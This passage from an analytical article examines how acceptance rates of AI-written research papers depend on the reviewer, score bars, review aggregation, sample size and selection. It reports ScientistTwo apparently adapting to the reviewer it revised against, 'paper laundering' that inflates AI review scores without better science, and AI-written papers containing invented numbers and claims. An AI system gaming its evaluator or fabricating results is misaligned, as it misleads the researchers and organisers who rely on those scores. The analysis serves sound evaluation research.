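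The ICAIS results seem to point the other way. Pan and colleagues found that AI-generated papers had lower average AI scores than human-written ones, among both accepted and rejected papers. They conclude that the AI reviewers did not systematically favour AI writing. Comparing papers with the same human decision is a reasonable but rough way to allow for quality. The rejected AI-generated papers, for instance, may have been much worse than the rejected human-written ones, and a bias in their favour could have hidden part of the difference. Some authors in the human-written track may also have used a language model to polish their text.

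The Stanford reviewer's results also show that AI writing is not enough to earn a good review. Zhang and colleagues judged its reviews favourable for 41% of the papers by Claude Code (running on Claude Opus 4.6), 13% of those by Codex (GPT-5.4) and 5% of those by Kimi Code (Kimi K2.5), compared with 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected.

These findings are compatible, because a reviewer can give a small bonus for AI-style writing and still give most AI-written papers low scores for other faults. The bonus matters most for systems whose papers are near the acceptance threshold, which are also the systems that developers most want to compare with people.

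The evidence on leniency in general is more mixed. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on hypotheses that AI models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while AI judges placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores had little effect. The judges also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI-generated hypotheses 6.67 and the scientists' 4.36 on a scale from 1 to 9.

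Bao and colleagues tested short hypotheses, mostly from biology and medicine, but a full paper gives a reviewer far more to criticise. GPT-5 at Agents4Science and the early AI Scientist reviewer were both harsh on full papers. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers were often too critical of minor issues. Leniency therefore seems to depend on the model, the prompt and the material, so a developer can't assume that an automated reviewer is lenient or strict without testing it on papers with known outcomes.

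### The same systems under different reviewers

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports the best controlled comparison under a single reviewer. ScientistOne is a Google system that traces each claim in a paper back to its evidence. Meng and colleagues ran it and four other systems three times on each of five computer-systems problems, such as scheduling database transactions, producing 15 papers per system. All five systems and the automated reviewer, ScholarPeer, used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

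ScholarPeer accepted six of ScientistOne's 15 papers, two of AI Researcher's and one of DeepScientist's. It accepted none from AutoResearchClaw or AI Scientist v2. ScientistOne also had the highest average rating, 4.5 out of 10, compared with 3.4 for AI Researcher. But even if the two systems had the same chance of acceptance, a gap as wide as six to two would turn up about a fifth of the time. The same system could also get very different scores on one problem: ScientistOne's three papers on balancing the load between parts of a language model scored 1, 3 and 8. (Counting only the best of each three runs raises ScientistOne's result to four out of five.)

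Using one model for every system removes a major source of unfairness, but two others remain. Several of ScientistOne's developers also built ScholarPeer, and their idea of a good paper may match the criteria ScholarPeer applies. AI Scientist v2 was also a poor fit for the problems. Its standard instructions are written for training machine learning models, and most of its first runs trained one. Meng and colleagues had to rewrite its goals before it produced valid solutions.

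A later Google system, ScientistTwo, has much higher acceptance rates. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran the system with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on problems from 107 accepted conference papers. It had to improve on each paper's published method, and it succeeded for 86 of them. ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of the 86 resulting papers, and the Stanford reviewer accepted 72.1%. Nam and colleagues also ran both reviewers on papers released by the developers of earlier systems. The table combines their results with those of Meng and colleagues and of MLReplicate.

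| System | ICAIS platform (MLReplicate) | ScholarPeer (Meng and colleagues) | ScholarPeer (Nam and colleagues) | Stanford reviewer (Nam and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Date of results* | *2025–26* | *2026* | *2026* | *2026* |
| *Models behind the papers* | *2024 and early 2025 models* | *Gemini 3.1 Pro* | *Varied* | *Varied* |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| AI Researcher | 1 of 8 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
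| CycleResearcher | 1 to 3 of 8 | – | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepScientist | – | 1 of 15 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| AutoResearchClaw | – | 0 of 15 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| ScientistOne | – | 6 of 15 | 3 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| ScientistTwo | – | – | 79 of 86 | 62 of 86 |

The columns differ in topics, models and how people selected the papers, as well as in the reviewer. A person probably made the final decisions on the ICAIS platform. Many of the samples are also too small to support firm conclusions. A system with a 50% chance of acceptance for each paper would get zero out of three one time in eight. AI Scientist v2 has done better with human reviewers, who gave one of its three papers a passing score at an ICLR 2025 workshop. But its developers had picked the three from a larger batch, and the workshop accepted 70% of all submissions.

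Meng and colleagues report that ScholarPeer accepted six of ScientistOne's 15 papers (40%), while Nam and colleagues report that it accepted three of 21 (14%). The 21 may include the original 15, since Meng and colleagues also ran ScientistOne on six further tasks. If so, ScholarPeer rejected at least three of the six papers it had accepted the first time. A different model behind ScholarPeer or random variation between its runs could explain this.

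In another case, Nam and colleagues gave four papers accepted at Agents4Science to ScholarPeer and the Stanford reviewer, and both rejected all four.

The gap between ScientistTwo's 91.9% and 72.1% might suggest that ScholarPeer is the more lenient reviewer. The main cause is probably that ScientistTwo uses ScholarPeer while it writes. After each draft, ScholarPeer reviews the paper, and the system runs more experiments and revises the text to answer the criticism. It stops when the score reaches 8 or the allowed number of rounds runs out. (On the ICLR 2026 scale, which *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) includes in its prompt for three models, 8 means "accept, good paper".) Nam and colleagues are open about this and use the Stanford reviewer as an independent check. They also report the acceptance rates after each round for 49 of the papers:

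| Rounds of revision | ScholarPeer | Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 93.9% | 69.4% |

Before any revision, ScholarPeer and the Stanford reviewer accepted almost the same share of papers. The first round of revision raised both rates a good deal, so the changes seem to have helped with reviewers in general. The second round raised only ScholarPeer's rate, while the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer papers, so by then the system was probably adapting to ScholarPeer in particular. Overall, revision raised the acceptance rate by 47 percentage points under ScholarPeer but by only about 20 under the Stanford reviewer, which ScientistTwo had not used.

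Nam and colleagues also ran the 107 original human-written papers through both reviewers. Adding up their results for the three conferences gives this comparison:

| Papers | ScholarPeer | Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 107 human-written papers | 74% | 88% |
| 86 ScientistTwo papers | 92% | 72% |

The choice of reviewer can change which side comes out ahead, as well as the size of the acceptance rates. Under ScholarPeer, ScientistTwo has a higher acceptance rate than the people whose work it built on, but under the Stanford reviewer its rate is 16 percentage points lower than theirs. Nine experienced human reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with human-written ones and rated the two groups as equal overall.

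## How much does the rate depend on where the bar is set?

The acceptance rate is the share of a system's papers whose review scores reach the bar, so it depends on how widely the scores are spread as well as on their average. Suppose two systems both average 5 out of 10 and the bar is 6. If nearly all of one system's papers score between 4.5 and 5.5, almost none will pass. If the other system writes both terrible papers and very good ones, a fair number will pass.

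When the scores roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the acceptance rate A is

A = 1 − Φ((b − μ) / σ)

where b is the bar, μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above the average. With an average of 5 and a bar of 6, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an acceptance rate of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 gives 16%. If the bar is below the average, a wider spread lowers the rate instead. With a bar of 4, the same two systems would pass 98% and 84%.

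Two systems with different spreads have the same acceptance rate at exactly one bar:

b* = (μ₁σ₂ − μ₂σ₁) / (σ₂ − σ₁)

Above b*, the system with the wider spread has the higher rate, even if its average is lower. Below b*, the other system does.

### Two cut-offs for the same papers

In their ResearchArena experiment (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues applied two cut-offs to the same set of reviews. They ran each of three general-purpose coding agents three times on each of 13 computer science topics, for 39 papers per agent. They used the Stanford reviewer to score these papers and 102 papers by FARS, an automated research system from the company Analemma that had chosen its own topics. The last column of the table shows the share of reviews whose wording they judged favourable.

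| System | Average score | Standard deviation | Score of at least 5 | Score of at least 6 | Favourable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 0.70 | 82% | 21% | 41% |
| FARS | 5.06 | 0.62 | 76% | 1% | 22% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 0.85 | 64% | 10% | 13% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 0.84 | 26% | 0% | 5% |

Codex looks ten times as successful as FARS when the bar is a score of 6, but FARS leads when the bar is 5. FARS is also well ahead of Codex on the verdicts.

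FARS has the higher average and Codex has the wider spread, so the formula predicts that both would pass about 29% of their papers at a bar of about 5.4. At a bar of 6, it predicts 10% for Codex, which matches the actual rate. For FARS it predicts 6.5%, or six or seven papers, but only one scored above the bar. The scores of FARS papers evidently drop off faster at the top than a normal curve does. Codex's match is partly luck, because three of its four papers above the bar were on a single topic, datasets and benchmarks.

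The normal curve also cannot represent clusters of identical scores. Fourteen of Codex's 39 papers scored exactly 5.0, so its pass rate is 64% if the bar is "at least 5" and 28% if the bar is "above 5", while the formula predicts 47% for both. A developer could more than double the reported rate by counting papers that score exactly 5.

Spread does not fully explain the reversal between the last two columns, because the verdict is not determined by the score alone. Zhang and colleagues found that the Stanford reviewer recommended some papers with scores around 4.5 and advised against others with scores above 6. If scores follow a normal curve, FARS's 22% rate of favourable verdicts corresponds to a bar of about 5.55. About 23% of Codex's papers would have passed that bar, but only 13% received favourable verdicts, so the written reviews of Codex's papers were less favourable than their scores.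 This may be because Codex often presented its papers as small pilot studies, which a reviewer can find sound without recommending them.

The labelling may also have contributed to the gap. Where a review gave no clear recommendation, Zhang and colleagues inferred one from its tone, and they probably knew which system had written each paper, because they read the reviews and papers together. The sample is small, so even if FARS and Codex had the same chance of a favourable verdict, a gap this wide would appear about a quarter of the time. A gap as wide as the one at a bar of 6 would appear only about 2% of the time, although that calculation treats Codex's three papers on one topic as independent.

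ResearchArena's other set of scores, from three agents that read the code as well as the paper, shows a clearer reversal. Claude Code's papers averaged 4.59 and Codex's averaged 4.51, on the same topics and with the same reviewers. At a bar of 4, all 39 of Codex's papers pass, compared with 34 of Claude Code's. At a bar of 5, only two of Codex's pass, compared with 14 of Claude Code's. Almost all of Codex's papers scored between 4 and 5, so raising the bar by one point cuts its acceptance rate from 100% to about 5%.

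### A 6 from a person and a 6 from software

Zhang and colleagues use 6 as the bar because it is the acceptance threshold on ICLR's scale. But the 100 accepted ICLR papers they ran through the Stanford reviewer averaged only 5.59. A normal curve with their average and spread implies that about 24% of them would reach 6, along with 19% of the rejected ones. Claude Code's 21% looks similar to human work by this measure, but it is well behind even the rejected papers by the verdicts.

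The way the tool calculates its score helps explain why so few papers reach 6. According to Jiang and Ng's *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, a language model rates a paper on seven qualities, such as originality and the soundness of its experiments. A linear regression, fitted to 150 ICLR 2025 submissions, combines the seven ratings into one score. When the ratings predict the human score only moderately well, the regression's predictions fall closer to the average than the human scores do, so very high and very low scores become rare. Jiang and Ng treat 5.5 or below as a low score, which suggests that a 6 from their tool is quite good.

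Human scores for FARS show the opposite pattern. FARS wrote 166 papers in its first public run. Tang, Sun and colleagues (*FARS*, 2026) recruited volunteer experts, who scored 140 of the papers from 0 to 10 and could also check the code. The table compares the experts' scores with the Stanford reviewer's.

| Reviewer | Papers | Average score | Score of at least 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer experts | 140 | 3.23 | 11.4% |
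| Stanford reviewer | 165 | 5.00 | 1.8% |

The experts, whom Tang and colleagues call the stricter judges, gave lower scores on average, but at a bar of 6 they passed six times as large a share of papers as the other judges did. The experts' scores were more spread out, partly because they could give only even numbers and partly because many papers had a single review.

A bar can also be too high to separate systems. Tang and colleagues ran the Stanford reviewer on papers released by the developers of six other systems. No paper reached the bar of 6, so all six systems had an acceptance rate of zero, even though their average scores ranged from 2.29 for the first AI Scientist to 4.13 for DeepScientist. Some of these averages come from only three papers, so the order of the systems is uncertain.

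Some automated reviewers, including the one in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, return an accept-or-reject decision, so the benchmark's designers don't have to choose a cut-off. The decision still depends on a bar, but readers can't see where it is or work out how a stricter one would have changed the acceptance rate.

### Fixed bars and quotas

A fixed bar and a quota can produce the same acceptance rate one year and very different rates the next. Suppose systems A and B each submit 50 papers, whose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The venue accepts 30% of them, using either a quota or a fixed bar at about 5.5. The table shows each system's acceptance rate after three possible changes.

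| What changes | A, quota | B, quota | A, fixed bar | B, fixed bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B's papers improve by one point | 14% | 46% | 30% | 68% |
| Both systems' papers improve by one point | 30% | 30% | 68% | 68% |
| A new reviewer model adds half a point to every score | 30% | 30% | 49% | 49% |

Under the quota, A loses more than half of its acceptances in the second row, although its papers are as good as before. An acceptance rate under a quota therefore measures a system against that year's other submissions, so a developer can't use it to show progress over time.

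A fixed bar registers progress, but the rate also changes when the reviewer does. In the last row, the papers are unchanged, yet both rates rise from 30% to 49% because the organisers updated the reviewer, which raised scores by half a point. That shift is small compared with the gaps between reviewers in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), where the average score was 7.3 from a GPT reviewer, 6.1 from a Claude reviewer and 4.3 from people. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* also reports scoring biases that differ between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models on the same ICLR papers. When a benchmark changes its reviewer model, the organisers have to rescore the old papers before comparing the new rate with the old one.

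Large human conferences accept papers somewhat as if they had a quota. The main track of NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of submissions in 2024, and its datasets and benchmarks track accepted 25.3%. *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* presents the close match as a first step towards aligning the two tracks. In 2025 the main track accepted 24.5%. The organisers of a new track for position papers wrote that future years should have the resources to "target a higher acceptance rate", so they treat the rate as something to plan for.

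These conferences usually publish no cut-off score, but researchers can estimate one from past decisions. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) fits a curve for the chance of acceptance at each average reviewer score:

P(accept) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × score)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The estimated bar, −β₀/β₁, is the score at which a paper has an even chance of acceptance. The analysis estimates a separate bar for each of 278 research topics, after rescaling the scores within each year because the bar changes from year to year. "The ICLR threshold" used in a benchmark is therefore an average over many topics in a particular year.

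The bar can stay about the same from year to year, even when reviewing is disrupted. After reviewers' identities leaked, ICLR had to reset all scores for its 2026 conference to their values before the authors' replies, and it gave the papers to new area chairs. ICLR (2026) still found that acceptance followed the reviewers' opinions in much the same way as in earlier years.

### Combining three reviews

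The bar also includes the rule for combining reviews. Suppose three reviewers score each of five papers from 1 to 6, and the required score is 4. The venue could require an average of at least 4, or it could require at least 4 from most of the reviewers or from all of them.

| Paper | Scores | Average | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 6, 6, 1 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
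| 3 | 6, 3, 3 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 4 | 4, 4, 2 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| 5 | 5, 3, 2 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Acceptance rate | | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Averaging and majority rule give the same acceptance rate but different results for papers 3 and 4. With averaging, one reviewer's high score can get a paper accepted even if the other two would reject it. Under majority rule, it doesn't matter how far each score is above or below the bar, so this rule would have limited Gemini's influence at Agents4Science, where the bar of 4.0 applied to the average. Under a unanimity rule, any one reviewer can block a paper.

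The rate also depends in practice on how reviewers' scores are combined. Of the 140 FARS papers that experts reviewed, 39% had an average score of at least 4, 31% had at least 4 from every reviewer, and 69% had at least 4 from one or more reviewers. The first two figures would probably be further apart if every paper had several reviews, but 45 papers had only one, so all three rules give the same result for them.

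The number of reviews can also change how hard the bar is to meet. No expert gave a FARS paper more than 6, so a paper could reach the bar, an average of at least 6, only if every reviewer gave it a 6. Fourteen of the 45 papers with one review met it (31%), compared with two of the 95 papers with two or three reviews (2%). About 15% of the individual reviews of those 95 papers gave a 6. If those 6s had been spread at random across the reviews, one or two papers would still have met the bar. Most of the papers behind the 11.4% rate that Tang and colleagues report therefore had only one review, as they point out.

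Research on human reviewing gives some reason to prefer the average. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) splits the reviewers of each proposal for telescope time into two groups, ranks the proposals separately by each group's scores, and measures how much the two rankings disagree. Ranking by the highest score led to much more disagreement than ranking by an average. In a mathematical model from *Mathematical Modeling of Competitive Group Recommendation Systems* (2012), a rule that penalizes low scores was the least accurate when authors did little to select what they submitted, while three kinds of average did about equally well. That case resembles an automated research system whose developers submit everything it writes.

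More reviews also make the result more stable. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) compares the top 27% of papers chosen using a few reviews per paper with the top 27% chosen using all the reviews, and the overlap grows with each review added. Both results concern the consistency of the ranking, but a consistent ranking can still be wrong if the reviewers share a blind spot.

### A published, frozen bar

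A benchmark's authors could reply that most of these problems disappear if they publish the bar in advance and then don't change the model, the prompt or the rule for combining reviews. They could no longer pick the bar that suits their system, and a later score of 30% would mean the same as an earlier one.

Scoring papers against a fixed rubric is a good way to keep the bar from drifting. *Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews*, a public catalogue of automated reviews of biology and biomedical papers, uses a fixed rubric with two published cut-offs. A score below 5.0 out of 10 counts as a strict failure, and a score below 6.5 counts as a major flaw. When the reviewer scored the same papers again, agreement was 0.967, where 1 is perfect, although it was 0.858 in one sample of ordinary published papers. The whole review procedure has to stay the same, including the model. *Intelligence Is Not the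 Bottleneck* (2026) graded ten papers three times each and found that a review followed by an audit gave steadier scores than a single prompt to the same model.

But a repeatable bar can still be in the wrong place. The biology catalogue includes 50 papers that human referees approved for selective journals. Their average score was 7.49, with a standard deviation of 1.38. Eight percent scored below 5.0, and a normal curve would put about 24% below 6.5. Perhaps the journals published some badly flawed papers, or perhaps the software is too harsh, especially since it reads only the main text and misses evidence in the supplementary files. Finding out which is right takes an outside standard, such as experts who check papers on both sides of the bar, because running the same reviewer again can't settle it.

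Systems can also be tuned to a frozen reviewer's preferences. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* describes "paper laundering", in which software rewrites a paper to raise its AI review scores without improving the science, for about $0.25 per paper. ScientistTwo also seemed to adapt to the reviewer it revised for, although its developers were trying to improve the research. If the acceptance rate climbs year after year under a frozen reviewer, the cause could be better research or better knowledge of the reviewer.

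### Reporting all the scores

A single acceptance rate is enough when someone has to use the bar to make a decision. For example, an organiser with enough experts to review 80 papers needs to know how many will pass the automated stage, and it matters little how far the others fall short.

For comparing systems, the full list of scores is usually better. Zhang and colleagues publish the score of every agent's paper, so readers can apply any bar they like:

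| Bar | Claude Code (of 39) | Codex (of 39) | Kimi Code (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5.0 | 32 | 25 | 10 |
| Above 5.0 | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| At least 5.5 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| At least 6.0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| At least 6.2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Claude Code leads Kimi Code wherever the bar is set, unless it is so low that all their papers pass or so high that none do. Its lead over Codex depends much more on the bar. Claude Code has nearly three times as many passing papers as Codex when the bar is just above 5.0, twice as many at 6.0 and the same number at 6.2. A developer who reported only one of these rows could accurately describe the two agents as equal or as far apart, depending on the row.

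## Which papers were counted, and how many were there?

Many published acceptance rates for automated research systems come from fewer than 20 papers, and in several cases the developers chose which papers to submit. A rate based on so few papers is uncertain, and choosing the papers usually makes it too high. Adding more papers selected the same way doesn't correct that bias.

EvoScientist, a system developed mainly at Huawei, ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *EvoScientist* that ICAIS 2025 accepted all six papers they submitted. One won the best paper award and another won an award from the AI reviewers.

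### Confidence intervals for small samples

Suppose a system has the same chance, p, of having each paper accepted. A 95% confidence interval is the range of values of p that fit the observed result reasonably well. The usual textbook formula for this interval fails for very small samples. For six acceptances out of six, it gives 100% plus or minus zero, even though p could be well below 100%.

An exact interval uses the binomial distribution instead. If a venue accepts k of n papers, the lower limit is the value of p at which k or more acceptances would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the value at which k or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Two cases are easy to work out by hand:

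- For six of six, the lower limit L satisfies L⁶ = 0.025, so L = 54%.
- For none of eight, the upper limit U satisfies (1 − U)⁸ = 0.025, so U = 37%.

The table gives exact intervals for these and other results.

| System and venue | Models from | Accepted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist, ICAIS 2025 | 2025 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 54–100% |
| AI Scientist v2, ICLR 2025 workshop | Early 2025 or before | 1 of 3 | 33% | 1–91% |
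| Agent Laboratory, MLReplicate | Early 2025 | 5 of 8 | 63% | 24–91% |
| Either AI Scientist version, MLReplicate | 2024 | 0 of 8 | 0% | 0–37% |
| All reviewed papers, MLReplicate | 2024 and early 2025 | 10 of 37 | 27% | 14–44% |
| ScientistOne, ScholarPeer | 2026 | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
| ScientistTwo, ScholarPeer | 2026 | 79 of 86 | 92% | 84–97% |

We can learn almost nothing about the underlying rate from one acceptance out of three. Even zero acceptances out of eight is compatible with a system that gets a third of its papers accepted.

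### Which rankings survive

Overlapping intervals don't always mean that two systems could be equally good, so testing the difference directly is better. Fisher's exact test assumes that both systems have the same chance of acceptance and gives the probability of a gap at least as unlikely as the observed one.

In MLReplicate, which counted eight papers from each system, Agent Laboratory had five accepted and neither version of the AI Scientist had any. If two systems were equally likely to have a paper accepted, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 2.6% of the time. For Agent Laboratory's lead of five to one over AI Researcher, the chance is 12%, which is too high to rule out luck. With eight papers each, even four acceptances against none would not meet the usual 5% threshold.

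Picking the winner after seeing the results also exaggerates its lead. If all six systems had been equally good, one of them would have received at least five of the ten acceptances about 4% of the time. So Agent Laboratory probably had an advantage in MLReplicate, though its detailed instructions may explain that advantage. The order of the other five systems could easily be due to chance.

EvoScientist had six of six papers accepted, which is clearly better than the AI Scientist's zero of eight on the same platform. If the two systems had the same acceptance rate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about once in 3,000 times. EvoScientist's result isn't clearly better than Agent Laboratory's five of eight, because chance would produce a gap at least that large 21% of the time. Under ScholarPeer, ScientistOne's six of 15 is better than AI Scientist v2's zero of 15, a gap that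 chance would match or exceed 1.7% of the time.

All these calculations treat the papers as independent, random samples of a system's output. If developers submitted only the system's best papers, an interval applies to papers selected that way, and the system's typical output could be much worse.

### EvoScientist's six acceptances

Luck is a poor explanation for the acceptance of all six EvoScientist papers. If each paper had a 31.7% chance of acceptance, the average for the ICAIS AI track, the probability of all six being accepted would be 0.317⁶, or about 1 in 1,000. Even at the 50% rate of the human-written track, it would be only 1 in 64.

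This doesn't show that EvoScientist usually writes acceptable papers. Lyu and colleagues say they selected six research ideas and developed them into papers, but they don't report how many ideas they chose from or whether they dropped any papers. A system with the track's average acceptance rate would need to write about 19 papers to get six acceptable ones. Its developers would then have to pick out those six, but imperfect selection could be enough. If selection raised each paper's chance of acceptance to 80%, all six would be accepted about a quarter of the time.

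It also matters who did the selecting. EvoScientist generates up to 21 ideas for each research goal, compares them in pairs and develops the winner. That selection is part of the system, so it counts towards the system's ability. But if people chose the six ideas, or chose among finished papers, some of the credit belongs to them. Lyu and colleagues list 30 research topics for their other experiments, but these don't show who chose, because most of the six papers, whose subjects include heart recordings and wearable sensors, match none of the topics.

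The strength of the other submissions is also unknown. If MLReplicate's 37 reviewed papers were in the same track, as seems likely, they made up almost half of it. They came from older models and nobody had picked out the best of them, so 31.7% would be an easy rate to beat. The awards are some evidence that EvoScientist's papers were strong, but only compared with the other submissions.

### From attempted projects to accepted papers

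The share of attempted projects that end in an accepted paper is a product of three rates:

accepted / attempted = (generated / attempted) × (submitted / generated) × (accepted / submitted)

Developers usually report only the last of these. MLReplicate is unusual in giving enough counts to trace how 48 planned papers were reduced to ten accepted ones.

The first rate can differ a lot between models. In an experiment with the original AI Scientist, Yamada and colleagues gave several 2024 models one or two example ideas about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, and asked each model for 50 more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 37 of its 51 ideas into complete papers and GPT-4o only 16, largely because GPT-4o struggled with the typesetting language. The automated reviewer gave the finished papers similar average scores, 2.97 and 2.81 out of 10, so comparing only finished papers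 would have missed the main difference between the two models.

The best-known test of a fully automated system involved heavy selection at every stage. In 2025, the developers of AI Scientist v2 submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop on negative results and the limitations of deep learning. The organisers had agreed to the test, and reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short.

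Even this one acceptance is partly hypothetical, because the developers had agreed to withdraw the papers after review. Sakana AI's announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), acknowledges that the organisers could still have rejected the paper at the final stage. The organisers later said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. At that rate, three typical submissions would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance and about a 22% chance of no more than one. The result is consistent with papers as good as the workshop's average, but also with much weaker ones.

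The developers had far more than three papers to choose from. Yamada and colleagues give the counts for each of the three submissions:

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Manuscripts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold |
| Label noise calibration | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 | Below the threshold |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the threshold |
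| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 | 1 of 3 |

People chose the ideas that suited the workshop and seemed feasible. They then discarded experiments with faulty code, as well as manuscripts with problems such as broken citations or missing figures. The successful paper was one of 24 manuscripts on its idea.

One success from 37 manuscripts is 2.7%, but that isn't the system's acceptance rate either. Nobody submitted the other 34 manuscripts, and some of them might have passed. Many of the 37 were also different write-ups of the same idea rather than separate pieces of research.

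Yamada and colleagues argue that filtering only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers without it. That is a good answer to anyone who suspects that people improved the papers, which the developers say nobody edited. But one in three still doesn't measure how often the system succeeds. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) state in the system's technical report that the study asked whether at least one paper could pass, not what fraction would.

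The report also compares the selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is fair, because human authors also hold back weak papers, and the workshop's 70% acceptance rate reflects those choices. But a professor's judgment contributes to a lab's success, and the workshop result likewise measures AI Scientist v2 together with the experienced researchers who chose its papers.

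A smaller project shows how much an acceptance rate can change when failed attempts are counted. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, by a team from the research group Lossfunk, describes four attempts to take an idea to a finished paper using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The team submitted the fourth to Agents4Science 2025, which accepted it as a borderline case.

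The team's acceptance rate was 100% of submissions but 25% of attempted projects, with exact confidence intervals of 3–100% and 1–81%. The three failed projects were harder, involving training complex models or coordinating several agents, while the successful one only required collecting and analysing responses from language models. A rate based on submitted papers would not show this difference, because the harder projects never became papers. The team also chose the ideas, gave further instructions during the work and toned down exaggerated claims.

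### Choosing the best of several papers

Selection inflates the reported score especially when the same reviewer both chooses the papers and provides that score. A review score reflects a paper's quality plus some luck, so the highest score in a group probably overstates the paper's quality.

Suppose a system's papers are all equally good, but an inconsistent reviewer gives them scores that average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If acceptance requires a score of 6, a single paper has a 16% chance of passing. If the system writes three papers and the developer reports only the highest score, the chance rises to 1 − 0.84³, or about 40%, even though the system hasn't improved. If an independent reviewer scored the chosen paper, its chance would be 16% again.

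In practice some papers are better than others, so part of the gain is real. The correlation between two independent reviews of the same paper shows how much. At a correlation of 0.4, close to that between two human reviewers of ICLR papers, about 40% of the gain in score would remain if an independent reviewer scored the selected papers. The table applies this to the same example, assuming normally distributed scores.

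| Papers to choose from | Average of the highest score | Chance of passing with the reviewer who chose it | Chance of passing with an independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 40% | 25% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 82% | 34% |
| 100 | 7.5 | Over 99% | 50% |

ScientistOne's results show the effect on real papers. Meng and colleagues report each system's average over all 15 runs and its average for the strongest of the three runs on each problem:

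| System | Average score, all runs | Average score, best of three | Accepted, all runs | Accepted, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6 of 15 | 4 of 5 |
| AI Researcher | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepScientist | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 1.9 | 3.0 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 5 |

ScientistOne's acceptance rate doubles from 40% to 80%. With a 40% chance per try, at least one of three independent tries would succeed 78% of the time, so extra tries alone can explain the increase. Selection also widens ScientistOne's lead over AI Researcher from 1.1 points to 2.6, because ScientistOne's scores vary more between runs.

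A best-of-three rate can still be useful to someone who plans to run a system three times and keep one paper. But it should be reported with the cost of all three runs, and the final score should come from a reviewer who didn't help choose the paper.

Papers can be selected by careful reading instead of by score. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and tries to improve its method, using Claude Sonnet 4 to write the code. The system produced six papers on each of three topics. An author who knew the original work well then picked one per topic after checking the text, results and code.

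The three chosen papers averaged 5.75 out of 10 from DeepReviewer, compared with 5.30 for all 18. On one topic the author chose a paper that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.5, because the higher-scoring papers contained more invented numbers and claims. Choosing by score alone would have raised the reported average but selected a less trustworthy paper.

### Tuning a system to its reviewer

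Developers can also use a reviewer's scores to change the system or its papers. CycleResearcher is an early example. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, first trained an automated reviewer, CycleReviewer, on human reviews from ICLR 2024. They then used it to train the writing model:

1. The model wrote three papers from the same list of references.
2. CycleReviewer scored all three.
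3. Training made the model more likely to write papers like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write papers like the lowest-scoring one.
4. The process started again with the updated model.

CycleReviewer also evaluated the finished system, accepting 35% of the papers from the smallest version of CycleResearcher, 30% of 955 human-written preprints, and none of ten papers from the AI Scientist.

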